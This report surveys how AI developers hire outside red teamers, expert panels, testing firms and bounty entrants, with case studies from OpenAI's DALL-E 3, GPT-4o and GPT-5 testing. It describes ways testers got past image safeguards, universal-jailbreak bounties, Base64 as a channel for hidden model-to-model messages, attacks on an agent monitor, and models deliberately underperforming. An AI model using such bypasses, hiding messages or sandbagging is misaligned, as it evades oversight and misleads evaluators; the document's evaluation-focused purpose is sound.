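# Outside labor in AI safety evaluation: red-teaming networks, expert panels and testing vendors

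## What evaluation work do AI developers buy from outside, and who supplies it?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test their models for dangerous abilities and for weak protections against misuse. Their own staff do much of this testing, but they also use outsiders: scientists who give a few hours a year, specialist testing firms, data companies with pools of contract workers, and people who compete for a prize. The practice is recent. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has used outside testers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Some of the demand now comes from regulation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI,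 which requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, and Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to retain a third party for a yearly audit.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a risky field. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists the usual subjects: automated cyberattacks, AI research that a model carries out on its own, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's 2023 call for outside experts included a harmless sample test of persuasion, MakeMeSay, which measures how well one AI system can trick another into saying a secret word.

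Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account rules that limit what users can get from a model. They need their own tests. Outside testers of an early DALL-E system found that "visual synonyms", words for one thing that looks like another, got past the defenses against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened those defenses before release.

Success on one kind of test cannot replace success on the other. A model that refuses every question about viruses may still know a great deal about them, and if it refuses during a capability evaluation, its score will understate what it can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators state which claim a test supports and report how many answers they lost to refusals.

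Red teaming means probing an AI system for harmful behavior, dangerous abilities or ways around its safeguards. The term comes from military and security exercises in which one team plays the enemy. A red teamer may have a fixed target, but often starts without one and investigates whatever looks odd. Red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech mode, for example, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI used their recordings to build a safeguard against this fault and an automated test for it.

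Much of this work takes place on a pre-release model, a version that testers receive before the public does. The version they get largely determines what they can find, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs. An early version without safeguards lets testers see new abilities while there is still time to act on the findings, but it can be awkward to use, and later changes may make those findings obsolete. Attacks on the finished product are realistic because every filter and monitor is in place, but by then the public has it too. For some dangerous subjects, OpenAI also gives testers a helpful-only model, which answers any request, so that they can measure its abilities without refusals interfering.

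Outsiders usually learn about this work from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that system cards often cite third-party findings, some of which rest on non-public information. They also warn that readers can rarely tell from such public material exactly what conditions an evaluation ran under, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

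### Five kinds of supplier

The table gives the usual arrangement for each supplier. Individual contracts vary, most of all for testing firms.

| Supplier | Who sets the question | Who runs the test | What the developer receives | How payment usually works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual experts on call | The developer, with some room for the expert to widen it | The expert, largely by hand | Prompts, the model's replies, risk ratings and notes | A fee for time spent on a project |
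| Expert panels | The developer picks the field and the scoring questions; panelists may write their own scenarios | The panelists | Survey scores and written comments | A fee, which some decline |
| Testing firms | The firm in an independent evaluation; the developer in made-to-order work | The firm | Test results and a report, which the firm may also publish | A fee, costs only, free use of the model, or nothing |
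| Data vendors | The developer | The vendor's contract workers | Test prompts, ratings and labeled examples | A commercial contract with the vendor, which pays the workers |
| Prize contests | The developer | Entrants whom the developer has vetted | Successful attacks | A prize for success |

Experts on call cost a developer very little between projects. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a standing list of vetted specialists, asked members for as little as five hours a year. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a typical campaign, in which internal teams set the first priorities, choose testers to match, decide which version of the model they will see, write the instructions and build the interface. Once the testers finish, staff sort the findings against company policy and turn the useful ones into automated tests, which the developer can rerun for years without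 calling the experts back. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI took the testers' prompts as seeds and had its language model GPT-4 write many similar ones. It then used GPT-4 again to check that the system refused or rewrote requests that broke the rules.

Prize contests leave even less to the outsider's discretion. In April 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak (a single attack prompt that works across many requests) to get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, reply and finding. In July OpenAI (2026) made the contest a permanent private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. Entrants who fail to break the model earn nothing, although their failed attempts are also evidence about the safeguards. By contrast,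 OpenAI offers all the testers it calls third-party assessors money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result.

Outside testers are funded in different ways. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, asks some for-profit clients to cover its costs and takes no funding for other engagements. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do unsupervised, is funded by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. Developers have not hired METR in the ordinary sense, so whether its work counts as something they "buy" depends on how the term is defined.

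Data vendors and testing firms overlap. Scale AI, which made its name selling labeled training data, also has a research arm that tests models, and it signed an agreement with the US government's AI Safety Institute to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety policy that lists "red teaming vendors" alongside in-house experts and provides for using specialized firms and academics when risks require knowledge of a particular field. The "vendors" in such a policy could be either type of company.

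The table excludes government institutes because developers do not hire them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, but they do so under public mandates.

### OpenAI's three forms of third-party assessment

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes part of this work as three forms of "third party assessments", which it defines as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical abilities and safeguards.

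In an independent evaluation, an outside team runs open-ended tests of a risky ability, using its own methods and reaching its own conclusion. For GPT-5, outside organizations examined long autonomous tasks, deception, planning for laboratory work and offensive hacking. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model, and the teams working on biology and hacking received versions both with and without safeguards. Several teams could also read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

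In a methodology review, outsiders read the developer's methods and results and recommend changes, but do not test the model themselves. OpenAI used this form of review for gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download and alter. To estimate the worst harm a malicious person could do by retraining the model for biological or cyber attacks, OpenAI retrained it that way itself. Few organizations outside the large developers have the computers and engineers to repeat such an experiment. The reviewers spent several weeks examining test records and the retraining procedure, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response. It published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

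In expert probing, the remaining form, specialists try tasks from their own field on the model and record their judgments in a survey. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of biologists and similar experts tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model. They rated how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. These ratings are judgments about uplift, the extra success a person has at a harmful task with the model's help.

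OpenAI distinguishes expert probing from red teaming. In its post, red teaming means stress-testing particular safeguards in detail and supplying data for new evaluations. Expert panelists help judge whether the model as a whole could bring a motivated novice materially closer to doing the task in question. The distinction makes sense because a red teamer needs to find only one working attack, whereas a single striking conversation between a panelist and the model is weak evidence of how much the model helps in general.

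OpenAI classified this work differently in 2024. Ahmad and colleagues gave external red teaming four purposes: discovering new risks, stress-testing safeguards, adding specialist knowledge to risk assessment, and providing independent assessment. Their examples include scientists who helped evaluate how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, which looks much more like what OpenAI called expert probing in 2025. The "red teamers" mentioned in a 2024 document may therefore include people whom OpenAI would later have classified differently, so comparisons of headcount between the two years need care.

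### Extra staff or outside check

Who sets the question and owns the result is a better guide to what an outsider's work is worth as evidence than which of these labels applies. When the developer does both, the tester is effectively extra staff, but a tester who does both acts as an independent check on the developer.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three functions of third-party assessment in a 2025 report. In "supplementation", outsiders bring expertise the company lacks or add capacity when testing is intense, so the company doesn't have to keep large permanent teams for every possible risk. The other two functions check the developer's claims. In "confirmation", an outsider reruns the developer's tests or reviews the reasoning behind them, and in "robustness", an outsider tests the same claim by different methods. The Forum also says that employees can carry out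 open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the teams that did the original work, so it does not treat independence as the same thing as working outside the company.

By that standard, experts on call, data vendors and prize contestants mostly extend the developer's staff. Developers hire them partly to find problems that could embarrass the company, but the developer chooses where they look and decides what happens to their findings. SecureBio's published rules describe something much closer to a check. Under those rules, SecureBio chooses the methods, controls the analysis and the write-up, and discloses any funding. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from a report but may not cut unfavorable results.

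Many arrangements fall between the two. The biology panel wrote its own scenarios, but OpenAI chose the subject, collected the scores and used them in its own release decision. I think calling that "third party" would be generous. Even in an independent evaluation, the outside team may choose the methods while OpenAI keeps a right to approve publication. In OpenAI's sample contracts, the assessor is called a "Supplier". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier research into AI audits which found that many assessments called "external" were hybrids, in which the developer picked and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of negative results.

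Limited access also constrains outside testers, including those who take no payment. According to Charnock and colleagues, most third-party evaluators have reached models only through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model, so they see little of how the developer uses and supervises its models internally. In March 2026, one METR employee had closer access, spending three weeks attacking part of the system that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating an incident, but could not query the model involved.

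## How does a standing network of outside experts work?

At first OpenAI recruited outside testers separately for each release. In February 2022 it invited 23 researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI caused harm. It also brought in outside experts for the language model GPT-4, released in 2023. In September 2023 it announced the Red Teaming Network, which would remove the need for a new round of selection before every major launch. OpenAI describes the members as a "bench" of subject experts it can call on at several stages of a model's development.

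The network probably started too late for DALL-E 3. OpenAI thanks sixteen outside testers by name in its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, dated October 3, 2023. It was still taking applications for the network then, so it most likely recruited those testers the way it had before the network.

### Terms of membership

OpenAI's call for members listed 26 fields. Some, such as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, are useful for testing dangerous abilities. Many others, such as anthropology, education, law, child safety, finance and linguistics, have little to do with weapons or hacking. OpenAI wanted this range because models answer many kinds of questions, and a chemist's training doesn't help in judging whether an answer about a local election would mislead the voters there. Applicants needed expertise in a relevant field, an interest in AI safety and no conflicts of interest, but they didn't need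 technical skill or experience with AI. OpenAI also looked for people who spoke more than one language, and it favored a mix of countries and backgrounds.

Members of OpenAI's red-teaming network are not guaranteed work. OpenAI chooses members for each project by how well they fit it, and said it would favor new perspectives in later campaigns. It pays for time spent on a project, so members who are never chosen earn nothing. Each member agrees on hours individually, and the total could be as low as five to ten a year. Such short commitments suit specialties like biometrics or hidden messages, where few companies have enough work for a full-time expert.

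Members test under a non-disclosure agreement, and the work may stay confidential indefinitely, but they remain free to publish their own research. OpenAI notes that it has published many red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts, though the company chooses which ones to release. Between campaigns, members could discuss general methods and findings with one another, which one-off recruits had little chance to do.

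OpenAI presented the network as a complement to outside governance such as third-party audits. In a footnote, it conceded that "red teaming" had come to cover too many different methods and could give false assurance, but it kept the term because its collaborators already used it.

### What is known of its size and use

Applications to OpenAI's network closed on December 1, 2023. OpenAI told applicants that it aimed to answer them by the end of the year and might open further rounds "in the near future". In November 2026 the network's page still listed applications as closed. Neither the page nor OpenAI's later mention of the network in a system card gives the number of members.

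There is better evidence that OpenAI has used the list. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company worked with more than 100 external red teamers, who spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. It does not name the network, but the testers reported the same 26 fields of expertise, in the same order, as the 2023 call, so the two groups are probably related. ControlPlane, a security company, also links the network to its employee Torin van den Bulk's testing of GPT-4o and three other OpenAI systems.

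OpenAI does name the network in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the model's image generator. The testers came "from our Red Teaming Network and Scale AI", the data company. OpenAI gives no breakdown, so the network's members may have done most of the work or very little of it. The network's size can't be inferred from the GPT-4o headcount either, because some of those 100 people may have come from elsewhere and other members may not have taken part.

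OpenAI has since added arrangements for whole organizations. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

### Planning a campaign

Ahmad and colleagues describe the method OpenAI had developed by late 2024. They use "campaign" to mean a testing effort limited to one model or one area of concern. Planning starts with threat modeling, which means working out who might be harmed, by whom and how. Staff draw on early test results, past problems with content policy and the ways they expect people to use the product.

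Ideally, each field gets a few questions to guide the testers. In cybersecurity, testers might ask whether the model helps someone find and exploit software flaws, and whether that help changes how long an attack takes, what it costs or how much skill it requires. A tester working on bias might ask how the model would treat people of different religions if a bank used it to decide on loans.

Testing priorities vary widely between products. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous or power-seeking behavior. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and how the model depicted different groups of people. For o1, a family of models that reason at length before answering, it had testers try jailbreaks, prompts about planning real-world attacks, scientific questions, and AI research tasks.

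Staff also decide whether a field needs human testers. If a trusted benchmark exists, running it may be enough. According to Ahmad and colleagues, outside testers are most valuable when a system is so new that nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure.

OpenAI chooses the members of the group only after its staff have set the first priorities. It considers profession, education, age, gender, location and language, and may recruit individuals, academic groups or firms that specialize in red teaming. If staff overlook a danger when setting priorities, they may recruit nobody who would recognize it. Open-ended instructions reduce that risk, but only for dangers that the group's members know enough to recognize.

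### Which version of the model testers see

Ahmad and colleagues describe four kinds of access. In the table, "later training" means the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of raw data, when the developer teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| What testers receive | What they can find out | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release model without safeguards | What the model can do at an early stage, in time to influence the first rounds of later training | It is awkward to use, may not show the model's full abilities, and needs engineering work of its own |
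| Pre-release model with some safeguards | Whether refusals work, and which abilities later training has added | Its safety differs from that of the released product |
| Pre-release model with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether some of the surrounding filters work too | Monitoring and the enforcement of account rules may be missing |
| Released product | How everything works together, including enforcement and connected tools | The public already has access |

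A campaign can give testers several versions of a model in turn. GPT-4o's testing ran in four phases from early March to late June 2024. In the first, ten people tested an unfinished model that accepted speech and text, but only in single exchanges. Thirty people then tested versions with early safeguards, using images and longer conversations as well. In the third phase, 65 people tested versions close to release, and their results informed further improvements to the safeguards. In the last, 65 people spoke to the model in real time through the iPhone app. The four groups total 170, but some people may have taken part in more than one phase.

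It makes sense for the group to grow. A few testers can find the obvious faults in a crude early model, but to find a fault that appears in one conversation out of thousands, a developer needs many more conversations with a wider range of people.

### Instructions, interface and written findings

OpenAI tells testers what the model is, what staff already know about its strengths and weaknesses, which safeguards are in place and which risks take priority. In an exploratory campaign, testers choose what to test, while a structured campaign gives them fixed subjects, a hypothetical attacker and a set form for reporting results.

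The interface also affects what testers find. An API lets technically skilled testers send prompts using code, while the ordinary product shows them what a user would experience. OpenAI has also built feedback platforms that display several answers side by side, along with set questions for the tester. Ahmad and colleagues observe that a chat window encourages exploration, whereas a data-labeling interface limits people to narrow tasks and yields tidier records. DALL-E 3's testers used both the API and ChatGPT, whose safeguards sometimes differed, so an attack that worked in one could fail in the other.

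Testers usually write up each finding in a prescribed format, which includes a category and their reasons for the risk rating. This lets staff add a successful attack directly to a set of tests, whereas a general impression that a model "seems unsafe" would be much harder to reuse.

### What OpenAI does with the findings

Staff compare each finding with company policy to see whether an existing rule covers it and, if so, whether the model broke it. If no rule applies, they must decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Some findings concern quality more than harm, such as a model serving one group of users worse than another.

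The testers' control over the process ends at this point. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what counts as safe. A standing network lacks two things they say red teaming needs: thresholds set by outsiders, and ways to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers discover.

Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* also called for more openness about how the company acts on findings. The criticism seems fair. In the DALL-E 3 card, OpenAI gives what it calls "a few illustrative examples" for each category of risk, so a reader cannot tell how many other problems testers reported or how OpenAI handled them.

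### A worked example: DALL-E 3

In ChatGPT, a language model receives the user's request before DALL-E 3 does, and may refuse or rewrite it. Filters check the user's messages, and another checks the finished picture. An attack has to get past the model and all the filters.

The image generator often refused to make misleading photographs, or made unconvincing ones, but testers could get around both obstacles by asking for grainy security-camera footage. They also obtained pictures of famous people without naming them, by using words that hinted at who they were. When they tried to extract visual instructions for chemical or nuclear weapons, the diagrams were scientifically wrong, and the testers judged the risk to be minimal.

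Ahmad and colleagues report that open-ended testing exposed gaps in three areas: images suited to misinformation, jailbreaks that produced sexually explicit images, and images of self-harm. OpenAI built the automated tests seeded with testers' prompts for some of these gaps.

The system card reports the results of one such test, for pictures of public figures. OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 prompts asking for these pictures and ran them through the complete system. A program then looked for faces in the resulting pictures, a version of GPT-4 that can read images tried to identify each face, and people reviewed the labels. With an early version of DALL-E 3, 2.5% of the pictures showed a public figure. OpenAI then added refusals, a longer list of blocked names, more rewriting of prompts and a filter on finished images. With the launch version, none of the pictures showed a public figure.

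It is unclear how much of this test came from the outside experts. In the system card, OpenAI says that its test prompts came mainly from early users and GPT-4, and does not mention testers as a source. In a paper a year later, Ahmad and colleagues describe testers' prompts being used as seeds, but do not list public figures among the gaps. The testers found the weakness, but their prompts may not have gone into the 500.

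For a second test, OpenAI took another 500 prompts from its early users, choosing ones likely to produce a picture of a public figure. These were less direct than GPT-4's prompts in the first test. The launch version refused or blocked about 63% of them, but about 0.7% still produced such a picture. The zero on the first test therefore overstated how well the safeguards would work in real use.

Tests of OpenAI's filter for sexual images support the same conclusion. OpenAI scored successive versions by how reliably they ranked sexual images above harmless ones, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. On a test set labeled "redteam2", which presumably came from red teaming, the first version scored 98.4 and the final one 98.8. On images from early users, the score rose from 63.7 to 85.1. If OpenAI had used only the first set, it would have seen almost nothing to fix.

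By 2025 OpenAI was applying the method on a larger scale. For GPT-4o's image generator, it turned thousands of conversations from testers into an automated test with two scores, one for avoiding forbidden images and one for complying with acceptable requests. With filters alone, the system avoided forbidden images in 95.5% of cases. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised that to 97.1%, but the share of acceptable requests fulfilled fell from 94.1% to 85.6%.

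On a separate set of prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, the system fulfilled more than 99% of acceptable requests with or without the extra refusals, so the 1.6-point gain in safety may involve a smaller loss of helpfulness than it appears to. Red teamers test the limits of what a policy allows, so their conversations contain far more borderline requests than everyday traffic does. This makes the conversations useful for comparing two sets of safeguards, but not for estimating how often ordinary users will run into trouble.

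### The voice that GPT-4o copied

An automated test can only measure a fault that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's best-documented case of testing that revealed something new is the discovery that GPT-4o occasionally imitated a user's voice unprompted. The risk was not entirely unforeseen, because OpenAI already knew from its earlier speech system, Voice Engine, that a criminal might clone someone's voice to commit fraud.

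Many of OpenAI's existing tests would have missed this. To save work, OpenAI had converted written tests into speech, played them to the model and, in most cases, scored only the words of the reply. The transcript can be faultless even when the model replies in the wrong voice, which a person listening would notice at once.

OpenAI responded by training the model on a few approved voices and adding a program that compares the model's speech with the selected voice as it talks. If the voices differ, the program cuts the reply off. In OpenAI's internal tests, the program caught every meaningful deviation, but roughly one in every 20 to 25 alarms was false. OpenAI acknowledged that the system might cut off non-English conversations more often than necessary.

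Because the testers had many different accents, OpenAI could also use the recordings to build tests of whether the model worked equally well for different speakers.

Red teamers similarly found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in schemes such as Base64, which writes data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. OpenAI then built tests of whether one model could encrypt or compress a passage and another could recover it. The original finding was a curiosity, but it drew attention to a way models might pass messages that people could not easily read.

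### Where the method falls short

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign of this kind takes a great deal of money and staff time, and that smaller organizations may be unable to run one at scale. Besides the fees paid to members, it requires employees to prepare model versions, write instructions, build interfaces and sort the results. This is one reason OpenAI is so keen to turn findings into tests that it can repeat with less money and staff time. Automation can also take over some of the attacking. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an internal system that attacks its other models.

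Findings also go out of date when a developer changes the model, and an update can introduce a danger that an earlier campaign had no chance to find. A standing network should help, since OpenAI can call the same people back without recruiting again. It is not clear from OpenAI's public documents whether it does so routinely after a release.

Early access can give testers a private advantage, because they often have research or business interests of their own and see a model before their competitors do. The network's rule against conflicts of interest only partly addresses this, since the people who know a field best usually have a stake in it. As a mild example of the benefit, ControlPlane's website presents its employee's work for OpenAI as evidence of the company's expertise. A researcher who learned months early what a new model could do might gain much more. Ahmad and colleagues say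 the problem needs attention but offer no solution.

OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements make outside scrutiny harder, but OpenAI has a safety reason for them as well as a commercial one, since a detailed account of a working jailbreak could help people misuse the model. The paper also warns that disturbing material may harm testers psychologically, and recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

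Expertise is probably the most serious limit on a network of this kind. As models improve, judging whether an answer is dangerous takes more knowledge, and getting a dangerous answer takes more effort. Someone assessing a plan for a biological experiment, for example, must be able to tell a workable protocol from one that merely reads well. OpenAI recruited its network in 2023 for breadth, and asked some members for only a few hours a year. That suits a search for unexpected faults across many languages and professions much better than close technical work on a single hard question, which may take weeks.

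OpenAI still considers human testers necessary. Its *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024) summarizes a 2024 talk in which Lama Ahmad argued that automated methods still miss subtle risks that experts notice. She also described red teaming as a way to measure risk over time and cautioned against treating it as a solution.

### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft has chosen a different mix of research funding and testing. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026), it announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which its internal AI Red Team runs. Its stated reason is similar to OpenAI's. Microsoft says that most AI safety testing still happens inside individual organizations, though it gives no figures, and that no single internal team has all the technical, linguistic and regional knowledge the work now requires.

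The alliance has two parts. In the first, Microsoft has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents. In *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, Pistorius (2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000 for the group led by Emily Tseng, who studies digital safety and the misuse of technology in relationships. NYU (2026) reports a gift of the same size to its Alignment Research Group, which works on the longer-term risks of highly capable language models. Microsoft has not published the total, but it would be $450,000 if all 18 laboratories received that amount.

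These gifts are unrestricted. The laboratories owe Microsoft no test results, and the company says it does not want to steer their research toward its products. OpenAI, by contrast, pays individuals for defined work on its own models. Microsoft's gifts leave researchers freer but do not guarantee any particular test. The announcement describes the gifts as funding "the development of new AI safety assessments", but a laboratory could properly spend the money on something else.

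The gifts are also small. At an American university, $25,000 covers less than half of a postdoctoral researcher's annual salary, so it can support an existing project but is unlikely to fund a new testing team. Tseng, one of the recipients, was a postdoctoral fellow at Microsoft Research before joining the University of Washington in spring 2026 and, as Pistorius notes, contributed to Microsoft's AI safety work there. "External" can therefore include people with recent ties to the company, though this is not a sign of improper influence.

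The second part of the alliance is much closer to OpenAI's network. Microsoft is assembling specialists who will take part directly in red teaming where its own staff lack knowledge of a language, a culture or a type of attack. It has not announced the group's size, pay rates, hours or confidentiality terms. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives one number for the alliance, the 18 universities that receive gifts and have no obligation to test anything.

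## What can a paid panel of scientists show about a model's dangers?

A developer can't safely test directly whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Instead, it can ask specialists for their opinion after they have used the model, have specialists grade the model's answers, or run a controlled trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. Developers sometimes report all three under one heading, such as "red teaming" or "uplift", although the methods differ a good deal in cost and in what they can establish.

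| Design | What it can establish | People and time in one published case |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | What kinds of help the model gives, where it fails, and whether anyone who knows the field finds it alarming | 7 experts for 3–5 hours each (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Expert-graded answers | How good or how safe the answers are against a fixed standard or another model | 25 security specialists, hours undisclosed (GPT-5) |
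| Controlled uplift trial | How far the model changes novices' scores on the tasks set | 167 one-hour quizzes, after at least a day's practice per person (ChatGPT Agent) |

### The panels for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

The clearest account of expert probing is in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on its own. Seven people with professional and academic backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity tested the model for a total of 21 to 35 hours. Some tasks required the model to act, for instance by operating biological design software, while others required only knowledge, such as working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. The experts then filled in a survey about how well the model had done, how much it would help users with different levels of training, and how it compared with other models and resources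 they knew.

The experts rated the model's success at the tasks at about 7.7 on average, on a scale of 1 to 10. On knowledge tasks it performed about as well as a subject expert. It did worse when it had to act, possibly because of incomplete answers and technical glitches, which a later version might not have. The experts thought graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields would gain most, since they already have laboratory experience. A novice would still lack practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. The card gives no equivalent number for how much the model would help a novice.

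Two other outside groups tested the same model. Experts from Signature Science, a company that does life-science work for national security, wrote scenarios about inventing new biological threats. They found that the model summarized published work effectively but added no significant help beyond existing resources. They rated none of the conversations "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of risk. Eight staff members of SecureBio were more worried, reporting that because the model could combine many sources, it had some new capabilities that a malicious person would find particularly useful.

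OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability, which under its safety policy requires extra safeguards. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but it chose the designation because earlier models had already come close to the threshold and this one was somewhat better. OpenAI does not say how much the panel's opinion influenced the decision. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive proof. That seems right, since seven people working for an afternoon each were very unlikely to produce such proof.

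Much less is public about the GPT-5 panel. In its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI says that the experts identified where the model gave detailed help with a step and where it offered only summaries. OpenAI also says that the system cards for both launches covered the exercise, but it gives no headcount, hours or scores for a panel in the biology section of the GPT-5 card. It again chose the High rating as a precaution, describing the model as "on the cusp" and saying that the main aim was to be ready for more capable versions.

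The GPT-5 card does describe 19 contractors with biology PhDs, who spent about 380 hours over ten days looking for jailbreaks. They filed 46 reports. OpenAI judged three of them specific enough to be of practical use to an attacker, and says its monitoring would have blocked all three. The contractors were red-teaming the safeguards, so these figures can't replace the missing ones.

### Panels at Anthropic and Amazon

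Anthropic describes its expert panel and scoring scale in the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Specialists in chemical and biological defense, virology and biosecurity developed catastrophic scenarios with the model, generally using a helpful-only version, and rated its uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offers nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it provides rare insights that few experts could. The panel used a separate scale, from 0 to 3, to rate whether the resulting plan would work.

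The biologists' median score for uplift was 2. Two of the chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, a disagreement that an average would have hidden. The chemists may have tried different scenarios, differed in their skill at using the model, or disagreed about what counts as help. There are too few ratings to tell.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. It cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only an expert would catch. In a review on the forum LessWrong, MCNAIR points out that this conclusion rests mostly on what people saw in red-teaming exercises. The conclusion had also become less certain. In June 2026 Anthropic had called the same conclusion about the preceding model, Mythos 5, "much less clear" than for earlier ones. Anthropic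 still restricted both models' help with sensitive biology. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, reaches the same conclusion, partly because several of the weaknesses remained.

Amazon has named a contractor, Nemesys Insights. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the firm was among the outside assessors Amazon worked with on red teaming and uplift studies of its Nova Premier model. Amazon's safety framework lists expert red teaming and uplift studies as separate methods, but other developers blur the distinction. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card has an entry called "Expert red teaming and uplift trials", but the human exercises it reports had no control group.

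### What expert grading adds

Specialists' opinions are easier to compare when they all grade the same kind of answer by the same standard than when each explores a model freely for a few hours. To test GPT-5, OpenAI recruited 25 people from defense, intelligence, law enforcement and security to try to get help with planning violent attacks. They saw replies from GPT-5 and the older model o3 side by side, without being told which was which, and judged GPT-5's reply the safer one 65.1% of the time.

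OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval of 63.7% to 66.5% for that figure. An interval that narrow implies several thousand comparisons, yet only 25 people made them. It probably reflects how precisely OpenAI measured these 25 people's views, and is weaker evidence of whether another 25 would agree. In a similar comparison on biological weapons, people with PhDs or studying for them preferred GPT-5 on safety grounds 60% of the time, with a much wider interval of 53% to 67%.

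Experts can also write a test that others mark. OpenAI asked scientists to write out procedures they had used in their own laboratories and then add realistic mistakes, which produced 156 questions that nobody could look up online. Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, and OpenAI set the score for a model to beat at their 80th percentile, 36.4%. SecureBio also compares scores from its automated tests with those of PhD-level experts. For another set of questions, OpenAI wrote the marking scheme with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and had a language model mark the answers, after checking that its marking agreed with a biosecurity expert's. The developer pays for the expert labor once and can then mark every later model the same way.

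A good mark from the panel shows that the answer would satisfy an expert, but a novice may misunderstand a correct answer or never think to ask the question.

### Trials with novices

Only a trial with a control group measures uplift directly. OpenAI ran one on ChatGPT Agent in two waves. In the first, experienced members of OpenAI's red-teaming network who had no biosafety background checked that the method worked. For the second, a vendor unnamed in the system card supplied contractors trained in science or engineering fields other than biology.

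Each person took two one-hour quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions, one about a toxin and the other about a bacterium. They could use search engines for both quizzes and ChatGPT Agent for one of them. On the toxin quiz, people with the agent averaged 50.5%, against 44.7% for those without it. On the bacterium quiz, people with the agent scored slightly lower, averaging 36.9% against 37.8%.

OpenAI had planned the trial to detect a benefit of 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), which it called large. It tested whether the benefit exceeded that size and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Values this close to 1 mean that the scores fell well short of that benefit, not just that the study was too small to tell. Testing instead whether the benefit was smaller than 0.6 gives p-values of roughly 0.05 and 0.01, which is fair evidence against a benefit that large.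 A smaller benefit remains possible. OpenAI's figures for the toxin quiz imply a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and they are compatible with anything from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 15.

Smaller benefits are more expensive to detect, because halving the size of the effect quadruples the number of people needed. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 35 people in each group if the benefit is 0.6 standard deviations, and about 140 if it is 0.3.

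The panel and the trial tested different versions of the same model, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. The panel used a helpful-only version and found it nearly as knowledgeable as an expert. The novices in the trial used a pre-release version of the product, and OpenAI reports their results as a test of its safeguards. Their scores may have stayed low because the model knew too little, because it refused, or because an hour was too short.

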